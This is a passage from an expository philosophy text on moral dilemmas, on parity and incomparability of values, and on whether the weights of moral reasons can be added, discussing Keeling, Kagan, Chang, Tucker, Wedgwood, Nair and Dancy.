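4. If she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both A and B.
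5. So she ought to do both A and B (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
7. So it is not true that she ought to do both A and B (from 3 and 6).

Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other. Steps 1 to 3 just say that the lifeguard is in a dilemma, so anyone who believes in dilemmas must reject either step 4, which philosophers call the agglomeration principle, or step 6. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected step 6. On their view, the lifeguard can have a duty to save both twins even though she can't. Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected step 4. They could say that she ought to save the first twin and ought to save the second, but not that she ought to save both. McConnell accepts both steps and concludes that steps 1 to 3 are never all true, at least when the person is not to blame for the conflict.

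If the only reason for rejecting a principle is that it rules out dilemmas, the two sides have reached a standoff. But there are some independent reasons to doubt step 6. Suppose Kelly has promised to meet Dave at eight, and at seven she boards a train that doesn't stop until nine. At eight she can't meet him, but it would be strange if boarding the train had ended her duty. One could reply that her duty was to stay off the train, which she could have done. The lifeguard did nothing comparable, so we can't infer much about the lifeguard's case from Kelly's.

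As for step 4, it may be desirable to hire each of two candidates but not to hire both. Necessity is different, since if A and B are each necessary, then A and B together are necessary. McConnell thinks obligation resembles necessity in this respect. Pro tanto duties look more like desirability. There is a pro tanto duty to keep the appointment and another to help at the accident, but perhaps none to do both. This causes a problem for Williams and van Fraassen. If the lifeguard's two duties don't combine because they are only pro tanto, their opponents can accept both duties and deny that she is in a dilemma.

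A second argument uses neither of these principles. It assumes that no act is both required and forbidden, and that if a person ought to do something, she ought to do whatever that necessarily involves. The lifeguard ought to save the second twin, which involves not saving the first, so she ought not to save the first. But she also ought to save the first, so saving the first is both required and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the better argument. Its first assumption follows from the claims that whatever is required is permissible and that nothing permissible is forbidden, both of which are very hard to deny.

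Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second assumption. A doctor can't treat the victim of a robbery unless a robbery has happened, but her duty to treat him doesn't imply that there ought to have been a robbery. We could respond by limiting the assumption to things the person can still choose. This would exclude the robbery, but the argument would still apply to the lifeguard, who can choose whether to save the first twin.

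It does not apply so easily to Sophie, who has three options. Suppose it is wrong to name her son, wrong to name her daughter and wrong to refuse. If she ought not to name her son, it follows that she ought to name her daughter or refuse, but not that she ought to do either in particular. So no act is both required and forbidden. To get a contradiction, we would have to combine the three prohibitions into a duty to do none of the three, which requires step 4 again. This fits Peter Vallentyne's view that plausible principles may rule out dilemmas in which a person ought to do each of several things, but not dilemmas in which everything she can do is forbidden.

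Ruth Marcus argued that rules which produce dilemmas need not be inconsistent, because there may be a possible world in which people can always obey them all. A defence lawyer, for instance, may have a duty to keep her client's secrets and a duty to tell the court if he commits perjury. She could fulfil both duties in a world where clients never lied. But that doesn't help her when her client has just lied, or answer philosophers who think a moral theory should tell her what to do.

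### Guilt, regret and making amends

Williams and Marcus also argued that moral dilemmas exist because of how people feel after a conflict. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel guilty, and we would think there was something morally wrong with her if she didn't. If guilt is fitting only when someone has done wrong, and would be fitting whichever child she saved, then she does wrong either way.

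McConnell objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. Regret is fitting whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it, but remorse is fitting only if one has done wrong. In Edmund Santurri's example, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she caused, but she won't think she shouldn't have amputated. We can't tell regret from remorse by how bad the feeling is, because both can be mild or overwhelming. So even if we agree that Sophie should feel terrible, we can call her feeling remorse only if we already think she did wrong.

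Guilt may also make sense when nobody has done wrong. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill is driving carefully through a snowy village when a seven-year-old boy sleds under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming, but he feels guilty, and it would be chilling if he announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. The case shows that guilt can be understandable without wrongdoing, but not that it can be correct. A friend would surely tell both Bill and Sophie that they were not to blame. If the friend is right in both cases, Sophie's guilt doesn't show that she did wrong.

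Owing an apology is not good evidence of having acted wrongly. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) holds that an act is wrong only if it is an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. Someone who rightly breaks a promise may owe an apology for disappointing a legitimate expectation but does not deserve blame. Sayre-McCord also cites Adam Smith, who thought Oedipus had a great deal to atone for but was not at all guilty.

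This supports Ross's view that the man who stops at the accident must still make it up to his friend. But not every kindness to someone who loses out counts as making it up to them. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team, then encourages Belinda and gives her some tips. That is ordinary decency, and it doesn't show that the coach had a duty to pick Belinda. One difference is that Belinda couldn't complain if the coach gave her no tips, whereas the friend could complain if the man said nothing about the missed appointment.

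Lisa Tessman's defense of dilemmas relies less on feelings. She thinks some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that violating them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and no benefit can offset. If two such requirements conflict, the person is bound to fail. This describes Sophie's situation well, since nothing she does later could make up for the death of her child. But a loss can be irreparable without anyone having failed morally. A father who can reach only one of his children in a flood loses the other just as completely, and few people would say he did wrong.

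### The hiker and the cabin

Joel Feinberg gave a well-known example of an overridden right in 1978. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin. He breaks a window, shelters inside for three days, eats the owner's food and burns some of the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks he may do this and should pay for the damage. In Thomson's terms, he *infringes* the owner's rights but doesn't *violate* them, because he acts permissibly.

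The distinction explains why the hiker owes the owner something. If the owner's rights simply contained an exception for blizzards, the hiker would have taken nothing that the owner had a right to keep, so it would be unclear why he should pay. The fact that the hiker gained and the owner lost is not enough to explain the debt. If the hiker had taken the last room at an inn, and the next traveller had to pay more somewhere else, the hiker would have gained at the traveller's expense but would owe him nothing, because the traveller had no right to the room.

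Someone who prefers exceptions can imagine instead that the owner is at home when the hiker knocks. It seems wrong for him to bolt the door and leave the hiker to freeze. If so, he has no right to keep the hiker out during a blizzard, and perhaps has only a right to payment afterwards. On this view, a hiker who breaks in and later pays has respected all the owner's rights. Thomson's view and this one agree about what the hiker should do, but Thomson's makes better sense of the thought that the hiker should apologise as well as pay.

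### Why neither duty may win

Two duties may be exactly equal in weight, as the lifeguard's seem to be. Or one may be weightier without the person knowing which, as may be true of Sartre's student. McConnell notes that a historian can have evidence for each of two conflicting hypotheses without knowing which is correct, and this doesn't show that neither is. An opponent of dilemmas can therefore admit that he has no idea what the student should do. Or the two duties may not be precisely comparable. The student might then learn everything about the war and his mother, and still find that neither duty was weightier and that they weren't exactly equal.

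The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves *incomparable* for options that stand in no positive relation of value. Incommensurability and dilemmas can each occur without the other, though people often associate them. Sophie's options, for example, may be equally bad, which would make them comparable. James Griffin warns against confusing incommensurability with irreplaceability. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may be sure that two scoops of vanilla are better than one of chocolate, and still feel that the vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate.

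If neither duty is weightier, the natural conclusion is that the person may do either act. In a dilemma, by contrast, he ought to do both. A defender of dilemmas therefore has to show that each duty still binds the person all things considered, and it isn't enough to show that neither is weightier.

### Small improvements and parity

We can test whether two options are exactly tied or can't be precisely compared by slightly improving one of them. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

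The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a moral case in which beating up a man called Jerry is the only way to save five lives. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Neither the reasons to save the five nor the reasons to respect Jerry's right outweigh the other.
2. The reasons to save six people are weightier than the reasons to save five.
3. The reasons to save six do not outweigh the reasons to respect Jerry's right.
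4. So the reasons to save the five and the reasons to respect Jerry's right are not exactly equal.

The conclusion follows, because if the two were equal, anything weightier than one would be weightier than the other. Many people will reject the first premise, since five lives seem to matter far more than a beating. They can imagine Jerry suffering worse and worse injuries until they are no longer sure. But being unsure which side outweighs the other doesn't show that neither does, which is what the premise says. Someone who can't tell whether saving five lives justifies hurting Jerry probably can't tell whether saving six does, even if there is a correct answer in both cases.

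Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that options are never incomparable, because there are more ways to compare things than people usually suppose. Two things may be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that the small difference between neighbours could not turn comparability into incomparability, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. However, the same kind of reasoning seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

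Parity matters to Chang partly because she thinks a choice is justified only if the options compare in some way. On her view, either saving the five or sparing Jerry would be justified if the two are on a par, but neither would be if they were incomparable. Others, including Raz, think an option is justified as long as it isn't worse than the alternatives, so one may choose either even if they are incomparable.

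Both views make some choices look odd. Suppose someone chooses music over law, later swaps it for a slightly worse legal career, and then swaps that for a slightly worse musical career than her first. If each pair is on a par, she was justified every time, even though she ended up worse off. John Broome thinks this is acceptable if she disowns her earlier choices. Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to stay in a career by committing herself to it.

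Caspar Hare describes a puzzle about risk. Suppose law and music are on a par, and a small bonus wouldn't change that. You can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives you law with a bonus for heads and music with a bonus for tails. The second gives you music for heads and law for tails, without a bonus. Hare recommends the first, since it guarantees a bonus and otherwise offers the same chances. But however the coin lands, the first gamble's result is not better than what the second would have given you.

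### Whether anything is incomparable

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that hard cases never involve incomparability. They defend a general principle about words like "better", "funnier" and "more reason". If we can assess two things for a quality, then either one has more of it or they have it equally. The principle rules out parity as well as incomparability.

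They first argue from ordinary inferences. If Alex had no less reason to study than Robin, it seems to follow that Alex had at least as much reason. But if their reasons were incomparable or on a par, the first claim would be true and the second false. One might answer that we assume things are comparable when we use such words. Dorr and colleagues reply that we can say "even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she won't get an A" without assuming anything about how the papers compare.

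Their second argument uses a chain. Suppose that two clarinet careers that differ by ten dollars a year are both incomparable with some law career. If this holds at every salary, we can build a long chain from terrible careers to excellent ones, in which each career is incomparable with the next. The first career isn't good and the last one is, so somewhere in the chain a career that isn't good must be next to one that is. But surely a good career is better than one that isn't, so those two are comparable. If the chain has a gap there, it must also have one between good careers and very good ones, and so on, and nothing explains why hard comparisons should disappear at those points. The argument works equally well for duties, since a stringent duty is surely more stringent than one that isn't.

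*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) replies to the arguments that rely on the principle that good things are always better than things that aren't good. Anyone who rejects the principle needs to explain how it could fail. Perhaps a career is good if it is better than some benchmark. Another career might then fail to be good because it is incomparable with the benchmark, and it might be incomparable with the good career too. This is coherent, but it sounds wrong to say that one career is good, another is not, and the first is no better than the second. The inference about Alex and Robin needs a separate answer, because it doesn't use this principle.

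Dorr and colleagues think the small-improvement argument confuses incomparability with vagueness. When we say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, we may mean only that he is a borderline case. Similarly, when we say that neither the five lives nor Jerry's right outweighs the other, we may mean only that neither *definitely* does. On that reading, the premises about five and six lives could both be true even if one side is in fact weightier. Dorr and colleagues also point out that the argument sounds pedantic in everyday life. If a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, nobody objects that teaching one more class would then have made one candidate's CV better than the other's.

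This explanation implies that some particular number of lives is the first to outweigh Jerry's right, although it is vague which number that is. Dorr and colleagues find this no harder to believe than the idea that one extra cent of pay could turn a mediocre career into a good one. But whether the two sides are on a par or it is merely vague which is weightier affects what we may do. Suppose that an act is permissible whenever the reasons for an alternative don't outweigh the reasons for it. If five lives and six are both on a par with Jerry's right, we may either beat him up or leave him alone, whichever number is at stake. If it is merely vague which side is weightier, one of the two choices is wrong unless the sides are exactly tied. Cook's suggestion that killing one person to save between fifty and a hundred is permissible but not required therefore fits parity better than vagueness.

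## Whether the weights of several considerations can be added

In many decisions, more than one consideration favours the same option. In the case of the traveller who passes someone with a sprained ankle, suppose that helping has a weight of 30. On the other side are his promise to meet his friend (15), the favour he owes the friend (10) and the wrong he did in the past by failing to turn up (10). Helping outweighs each of these alone, but if their weights can be added, they total 35 and he should drive on.

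Adding the weights of separate reasons often gives the right answer. Shyam Nair, in *“Adding Up” Reasons* (2021), imagines having to pay a 25-dollar toll to cross a bridge to a cinema and a restaurant. Neither the film nor the meal alone would be worth the toll, but the two together would be. Now suppose the film and the restaurant's only sitting are at the same time. Both are still reasons to cross, but together they are no stronger than either is alone. We need to know why the weights add up in the first case but not in the second.

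### The additive model

Geoff Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states the additive model formally. We list the considerations that bear on an act and give each a value *x*, which is 1 if the consideration is present and −1 if it is absent. Each also has a weight *w*, which is positive if its presence counts for the act and negative if its presence counts against it. The model favours the act if

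*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > 0

Some versions use "≥ 0", so that the act also passes when the two sides are equal. In Keeling's example, you decide whether to go to the dentist based on whether you have a toothache and whether you will have to pay. The toothache has a weight of 3 and paying has a weight of −1. If you have a toothache and must pay, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so you should go. If you have no toothache and the visit is free, the sum is −3 + 1 = −2, so you shouldn't.

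The model assumes that we can work out what each consideration contributes without looking at the others, so whether the toothache counts, and how much, can't depend on the price. Keeling mentions two attractions besides simplicity. The model fits the experience of being pulled in different directions when we make a decision, and it would justify comparing two cases that differ in only one respect, a method moral philosophers use constantly.

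### Kagan's additive fallacy

James Rachels used this method in a well-known pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Rachels (1979) calls this claim the Equivalence Thesis in *Killing and Starving to Death* and accepts that it is radical. If the thesis is right and most killings are still worse than most cases of letting die, that must be because of something else, such as the killer's motives.

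The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an objection from Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988). Rachels's inference assumes that if a factor matters morally at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would be true if the factor added the same amount to every act's wrongness. Finding that killing adds nothing in the bathroom cases would then show that it adds nothing anywhere. But factors may combine in some way other than addition.

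Suppose that a death makes an act 100 units wrong, and that a person who merely lets someone die has an excuse that depends on what a rescue would have cost him. The rule might be

wrongness = 100 − (*L* × *C*)

where *L* is 1 for letting die and 0 for killing, and *C* is the cost that the person avoids. Jones could have saved the boy at no cost except the inheritance, which we can ignore, so *C* is 0. For someone who would have to suffer severe burns, let *C* be 80.

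| | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
| The person avoids no real cost | 100 | 100 |
| The person avoids severe burns | 100 | 20 |

The two acts in the top row, Rachels's pair, are equally wrong. In the bottom row, pushing a stranger into the flames to escape being burned is far worse than failing to rescue him. Rachels could attribute this difference to the harm the agent avoids rather than to the killing. But if that harm were a separate factor that was simply added or subtracted, it would reduce the wrongness of killing and of failing to rescue by the same amount, and in the table it doesn't.

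Although the figures are invented and don't show that killing is worse than letting die, they do show that Rachels's pair can't settle the matter unless we already know how the factors combine. A philosopher who started with the bottom row and concluded that killing is always worse would make the same mistake. We can avoid it by comparing cases in varied circumstances. The issue also arises in the theory of value. Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that people usually think adding values rules out "organic unities", which are wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts.

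### Heat, rain and two switches

In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose that running would give you 8 units of enjoyment, that heat alone or rain alone would cause 10 units of discomfort, and that the two together would cause only 6. You should run on a cool dry day or a hot wet one, but not when it is only hot or only wet. Adding the two separate discomforts gives 20 units for the hot wet day, which wrongly implies that you should not run.

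No other choice of weights would help, as we can prove with a case of Keeling's that has the opposite pattern. Two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It explodes only if the switches are in different positions. Both are now up, and at midnight two villains, who don't know about each other, will each try to get past the guards and flip one. We should panic if exactly one of them will succeed. If both will, the switches will end up in the same position and nothing will happen. Let *w*₁ be the weight of the London villain's success and *w*₂ the weight of the Chicago villain's. To get the right verdicts, we need all of the following:

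1. Both succeed, so we shouldn't panic: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0
2. Only London succeeds, so we should: *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 0
3. Only Chicago succeeds, so we should: −*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0
4. Neither succeeds, so we shouldn't: −*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0

If we add inequalities 1 and 4, everything on the left cancels and we get 0 < 0, which is impossible. So no weights fit the case. For the run, the signs are reversed, and adding inequalities 2 and 3 gives the same contradiction.

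The usual answer is that we should add only *fundamental* reasons, not the *derivative* reasons that depend on them. A villain's success is a derivative reason to panic, because it matters only if it might set off the bomb. Heat is a derivative reason not to run, because it matters only if it would make running unpleasant. Counting the discomfort itself removes the puzzle, since it is 10 on a hot day, 10 on a wet day and 6 on a hot wet day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this answer to Joshua Gert, Garrett Cullity, and Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar. The answer also works for another of Horty's examples, in which each of two symptoms suggests a disease that a certain drug would cure, but the two together suggest a third disease that it wouldn't. The fundamental reason to give the drug is that it would help the patient, and this reason is absent when both symptoms appear.

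Some fundamental reasons don't add up either. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain. If the pain weighs 40 and the severe pain 100, the total is still 100, because the severe pain already includes the pain. Similarly, Ross held that the duty to obey the law arises from gratitude, an implicit promise and good effects, so anyone who added that duty to those three considerations would count them twice.

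### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling accepts that an additive theorist can explain away the heat and the switches. His own argument uses two much more ordinary patterns. In some cases, either of two considerations is enough. For example, you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people if you could afford it, and you now pass someone who needs money. Either the promise or kindness would be enough reason to give. In other cases, both considerations are necessary. For example, a court asks you to confirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state. Confirming it would be dishonest if you didn't see him, and unjust if the state is illegitimate and he was right to plot against it. You should confirm it only if that would be both honest and just.

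Keeling proves that the additive model can fit one of these patterns but not both. When only one of two considerations is present, the sum is either *w*₁ − *w*₂ or −*w*₁ + *w*₂. These two sums add up to zero, so they can't both be positive or both be negative. If an act needs a sum above zero, the model can't represent each consideration as sufficient on its own. If a sum of exactly zero is enough, it can't represent both as necessary. Here are the results when each weight is 1.

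| Considerations present | Sum | If zero is enough | If the sum must exceed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Do it | Do it |
| Only the first | 0 | Do it | Don't |
| Only the second | 0 | Do it | Don't |
| Neither | −2 | Don't | Don't |

The weights are the same in both columns of verdicts, so only the rule for ties separates the grandmother's case from the witness's. We could use a different rule in each case, but Keeling thinks we would need to explain why. We can't say that the stricter rule applies in court *because* both considerations are necessary there, since that is the verdict the model was supposed to explain.

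Vague weights don't help. Suppose each weight is between 0.5 and 1. When only one consideration is present, the sum could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. If the act must come out ahead on every way of making the weights precise, one consideration is never enough. If coming out ahead on one way is sufficient, either consideration is enough.

An additive theorist could deny that one of the patterns exists, but Keeling thinks this would leave little point in adding weights. If two considerations were never sufficient together without being sufficient individually, we could just ask whether there was some sufficient reason for the act.

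### Adding a constant

One repair is to add a constant *b* to the sum. With both weights still at 1, a constant of 1 changes the four sums to 3, 1, 1 and −1, so either consideration alone is enough. A constant of −1 changes them to 1, −1, −1 and −3, so both are necessary.

Keeling rejects this for two reasons. First, nothing in our deliberation seems to correspond to the constant, so it looks like one reason too many. Second, the two patterns need different constants, and we have to explain why one applies rather than the other without appealing to the verdicts. The considerations involved can't explain this, because he thinks the same two can produce both patterns. Suppose the examinations office has confused you with a friend of the same name, so that you have his high mark and he has your low one. The examiner won't correct the mistake, and your friend is in tears. Telling him would be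 honest and just, and Keeling thinks honesty or justice alone would be reason enough, whereas in court both were necessary.

These objections are weaker than they look, because the dilemma depends on treating the absence of a consideration as exactly as important as its presence, which is often implausible. If you had never promised your grandmother anything, that would be no reason to keep your money. Keeling considers letting every absence count for zero. The model then fits the grandmother example but not the court example. If neither consideration in the court example is enough by itself, neither weight can be above zero, so their sum can't be either.

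But we needn't treat every absence alike. In court, an answer that isn't honest is a lie, which counts heavily against giving it. Suppose that honesty counts 10 for the answer and dishonesty 15 against it, with the same numbers for justice and injustice. The sum is then 20 if the answer is both honest and just, −5 if it is only one of them, and −30 if it is neither. In the money case, suppose that kindness and the promise each count 10 if present and nothing if absent. The sum is then 20 if both are present, 10 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The model now fits both cases with the same rule for ties.

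This is mathematically the same as adding a constant. In court, it is equivalent to giving each consideration a weight of 12.5 and subtracting 5. But the constant now comes from how much each absence matters, which we can judge before we know the verdict, so it is no longer an unexplained extra reason. This also explains why honesty has a different effect in the friend's case, since if telling him weren't a matter of honesty, it still wouldn't be a lie. The additive theorist must accept, however, that an absence can matter more in one situation than in another.

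Some of Keeling's other examples have an even simpler explanation. He imagines that you should buy a plant only if it both needs little watering and flowers in summer. If each advantage weighs 10 in favour of buying the plant and its price weighs 15 against, both advantages are necessary, just as the film and the meal were both necessary to justify the toll. Keeling excludes cases like this by requiring any other considerations to be balanced, but then he needs examples in which they are balanced.

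A constant doesn't help with the two switches, because adding inequalities 1 and 4 would give 2*b* < 0, while adding 2 and 3 would give 2*b* ≥ 0. The additive theorist still has to say that the villains' successes in this case are not fundamental reasons.

### Which reasons we may add

Jonathan Dancy complains that adding reasons treats them like butter on kitchen scales, where a kilogram weighs a kilogram whatever we put beside it. He thinks one reason can affect another's weight. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, agrees with him on this but defends the comparison with scales. He borrows Cullity's reply that physical weight also depends on circumstances. For example, you weigh slightly less when the Moon is overhead. We can still add the weights of the things on a pan, as long as we use the weights they have where we weigh them.

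Tucker therefore restricts addition in three ways. We first settle how the circumstances affect each reason, including any disablers and modifiers. We then count only fundamental reasons, and we count each bit of weight once. If two reasons overlap, we subtract the weight they share. For example, the top 60 per cent of a phone and the bottom 60 per cent share 20 per cent of its weight, so the whole phone weighs 60 + 60 − 20, or 100 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a principle of this kind Restricted Addition and says that it applies to complete courses of action.

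This explains the bridge example. Crossing is only a means to the film or the meal, so the reasons to cross come from them. If you can have only one of the two, adding the weights of the reasons for each would be like adding the reasons to see the film to the reasons not to see it.

The traveller's case is harder. We got a total of 35 by treating the past wrong as a separate reason with a weight of 10. But perhaps the wrong only makes this promise more binding, because he has already let his friend down once. If it makes the promise a fifth weightier, the promise weighs 18, the favour still weighs 10, and the total is 28. Helping, at 30, now outweighs them. So even if Restricted Addition is true, we can't use it until we know which considerations are reasons and which are modifiers.

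### Whether anything could count against Restricted Addition

Tucker discusses a case in which benefits count for less when there are more of them. Helping either Bert or Ernie alone would weigh 10, but helping both weighs only 18. The two benefits are fundamental and don't overlap, so this looks like a counterexample to the claim that weights can be added. Tucker answers that each benefit makes the other lighter. When we can help both men, each benefit weighs 9, so the weights still add up to 18.

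We can write any total as a sum. If the total had been 14, we could have said that each benefit weighed 7. Dalia Drai objects that this makes additive theories trivially safe from counterexamples. Tucker replies that an adjustment made to fit one case must hold in others too, and defenders of weight can give Richardson the same reply. Tucker compares inferring weights from verdicts to how scientists learn about electrons, which they can't observe directly, from their observable effects.

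To test this reply, suppose we can help Bert at no cost, or help both men at an extra cost of 8.5. If each benefit weighs 9 whenever we *can* help both, helping Bert alone is worth 9 and helping both is worth 18 − 8.5, or 9.5, so we should help both. But on the original figures, helping Bert alone is worth 10, so we should help only him. Tucker could say that the benefits make each other lighter only when a single act provides both. That gives the right result, but then we learn nothing from the two 9s beyond what the total of 18 already gave us.

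Restricted Addition therefore needs a general rule about how reasons affect each other's weight. For instance, the rule might be that equal benefits weigh 10 each for one person, 9 each for two and 8 each for three. Then helping three people would weigh 24, so a sacrifice weighing 23 wouldn't excuse us from helping, but one weighing 25 would. If benefits to two strangers weighed 18 in total and equal benefits to two other strangers weighed 14, and nothing about the two cases explained the difference, that would be evidence against the rule. If we kept finding such cases whatever rule we tried, we would have good reason to think that the weights can't be added.

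### Wedgwood's theorem

Ralph Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, tries to derive addition from more basic premises. He thinks reasons come from values, such as fidelity, fairness and self-interest, and that we should add the values rather than the facts we call reasons. Heat and rain are both reasons not to go for a run, but they affect a single value, how unpleasant the run would be, so there are not two values to add. We call each of them a strong reason because hot days are normally dry and wet days are normally cool.

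Wedgwood assumes that we can measure each value on a scale like Celsius, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the relative sizes of differences are not. He also assumes that we can evaluate uncertain prospects by weighting their possible results by probability, with some allowance for reasonable caution about risk. Finally, he assumes that if every value favours two options equally strongly, there is equal reason for both, and that if one option does at least as well as another on every value and better on some, there is more reason for it. The theorem follows from these assumptions by a result John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of a society's members. The total reason against an option is then the sum, over all the values, of how far it falls short of the best option on that value, multiplied by the value's importance.

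In Wedgwood's example, one restaurant has slightly better food and another is much cheaper. Suppose the cheap one falls short by 2 on food and the expensive one by 6 on economy. If the two values are equally important, you should choose the cheap one. If food is four times as important as economy, the cheap one's shortfall counts as 8 against 6, and you should choose the expensive one. Wedgwood thinks that these weights come from the agent's practical reason, and that a range of them may be reasonable.

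Wedgwood's argument relies heavily on the premise that if every value favours two options equally, there is equal reason for both. Suppose you toss a coin to decide which letter to send. One plan is to send a kind and honest letter on heads and an unkind, dishonest one on tails. The other is to send a kind but dishonest letter on heads and an honest but unkind one on tails. Each plan gives you a 50 per cent chance of kindness and a 50 per cent chance of honesty, so the premise implies that there is equal reason for both. But someone who thinks that kindness is worth something only when it is honest might multiply the two values. If each is worth 10 when present and 0 when absent, the first plan has an expected value of 50 and the second has an expected value of 0.

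That person will reject the premise, and it is hard to see how the theorem could persuade them. The theorem is still useful because it shows what else they must give up if they want to keep multiplying. Wedgwood also leaves a good deal of room for Dancy's view, because how the facts determine each value, which values provide reasons, and how important each value is can all depend on the details of the situation.

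### Reasons as evidence

Nair asks when weights add up, rather than assuming they always do, and starts with reasons for belief. Suppose a bird's feathers must be either black or white. You seem to remember a documentary saying they are white, and you also seem to remember a travel guide saying so. Your friend seems to remember a textbook saying they are black. We can measure how strongly a memory supports "white" by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier you would be to have it if the feathers were white than if they were black. If each of your memories is twice as likely if the feathers are white, each has a strength of 1 in base 2. If your friend's memory is three times as likely if they are black, it supports "black" with a strength of about 1.6. That outweighs either of your memories alone but not the two combined, which are four times as likely if the feathers are white and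 so have a strength of 2.

This works only if your two memories are independent given that the feathers are white, and also given that they are black. If the travel guide copied the documentary, your second memory may add nothing. Nair's measure also covers cases like the two switches. Suppose John and Bill avoid each other, and you want to know whether exactly one of them will be at a party. There is a 30 per cent chance that only John goes, 30 per cent that only Bill goes, 5 per cent that both go and 35 per cent that neither does. Learning that John is going raises the chance that exactly one will go from 60 to about 86 per cent, and so does learning that Bill is going. Learning that both are going reduces it to zero.

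Nair extends this to action by using Kearns and Star's view that a reason to do something is evidence that you ought to do it. The weights of two reasons then add up when the reasons are independent in the same way. But Kearns and Star's view creates a problem for this extension. If you are certain that you ought to stop for one badly injured person, a second victim can't make you more certain, but still gives you a stronger reason to stop.

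For philosophers who don't think reasons reduce to anything else, Nair recommends a decision-theoretic account that Itai Sher developed in 2019. In Sher's example, one reason to have a medical treatment is that it will prolong your life by at least one year, and another is that it will prolong it by at least two. We can't add the weights of these reasons, because the second includes the first. The account can handle this by measuring a reason by how much it changes an option's expected value. Suppose the treatment is equally likely to add no years, one year or two, so that you expect one extra year. Learning that it will add at least one raises this to 1.5, a change of 0.5. Learning that it will add at least two raises it to 2, a change of 1. Learning both also changes it by 1, rather than by the sum of the two changes, 1.5.

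This avoids double counting without a separate rule against it. But it takes the value of each complete outcome as given. If an outcome contains a saved life and a broken promise, we still have to decide how the two combine.

### Adding and averaging in people's judgments

Psychologists have asked a related question about how people make moral judgments of others, and in 1977 Colleen Surber concluded that people average intentions and consequences. Suppose that a very bad intention scores 80 for badness and slight damage scores 20. If the scores are added, a person who had the intention and caused the damage gets 100, which is worse than the 80 for the intention alone. Averaging them with equal weight gives 50, so hearing about the slight damage makes the person seem less bad.

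Averaging conflicts with the additive model, because how much the intention contributes depends on what else we know. But it would be odd to conclude that causing slight damage makes a malicious act better. People who hear only about the intention may instead assume that the damage was serious. People may also judge how bad someone was by a different method from the one they use to decide what to do.

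## Principles that allow exceptions, and how to reason with them

Before we can add the weight of a promise to the weight of a favour, we have to know whether the promise counts at all, and whether anything has made it heavier or lighter. We usually decide this using general claims, such as that promises extracted by threats don't bind. Some philosophers doubt that any list of such claims could be complete. Others have tried to say what a principle with exceptions means, and a few have worked out a logic for reasoning with one.

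### Holism and atomism

According to atomism, a fact that is a reason for an act in one situation is a reason for acts of that kind wherever it occurs. People usually read Ross as an atomist. He thought breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something else counts for more. Jonathan Dancy, who introduced the terms "atomism" and "holism" into this debate, defends holism, the view that the same fact can count for an act in one situation, against it in another, and not at all in a third.

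In one of Dancy's examples, I have borrowed a book from you, which is normally a reason to return it to you. Then I learn that you stole it from a library. Dancy thinks I now have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one to take it to the library. In another example, something looks red to me, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue.

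The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to show different ways context can affect a reason. If the audience will appreciate the remark, its humour is a reason to make it. The audience's appreciation is an *enabler*, a fact that must be present for another fact to count as a reason. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, and if the mood is too sombre, its humour may be a stronger reason than usual.

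Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it can be true even if some facts always count the same way in practice. Dancy has also conceded that a few reasons, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain, may not vary even in principle.

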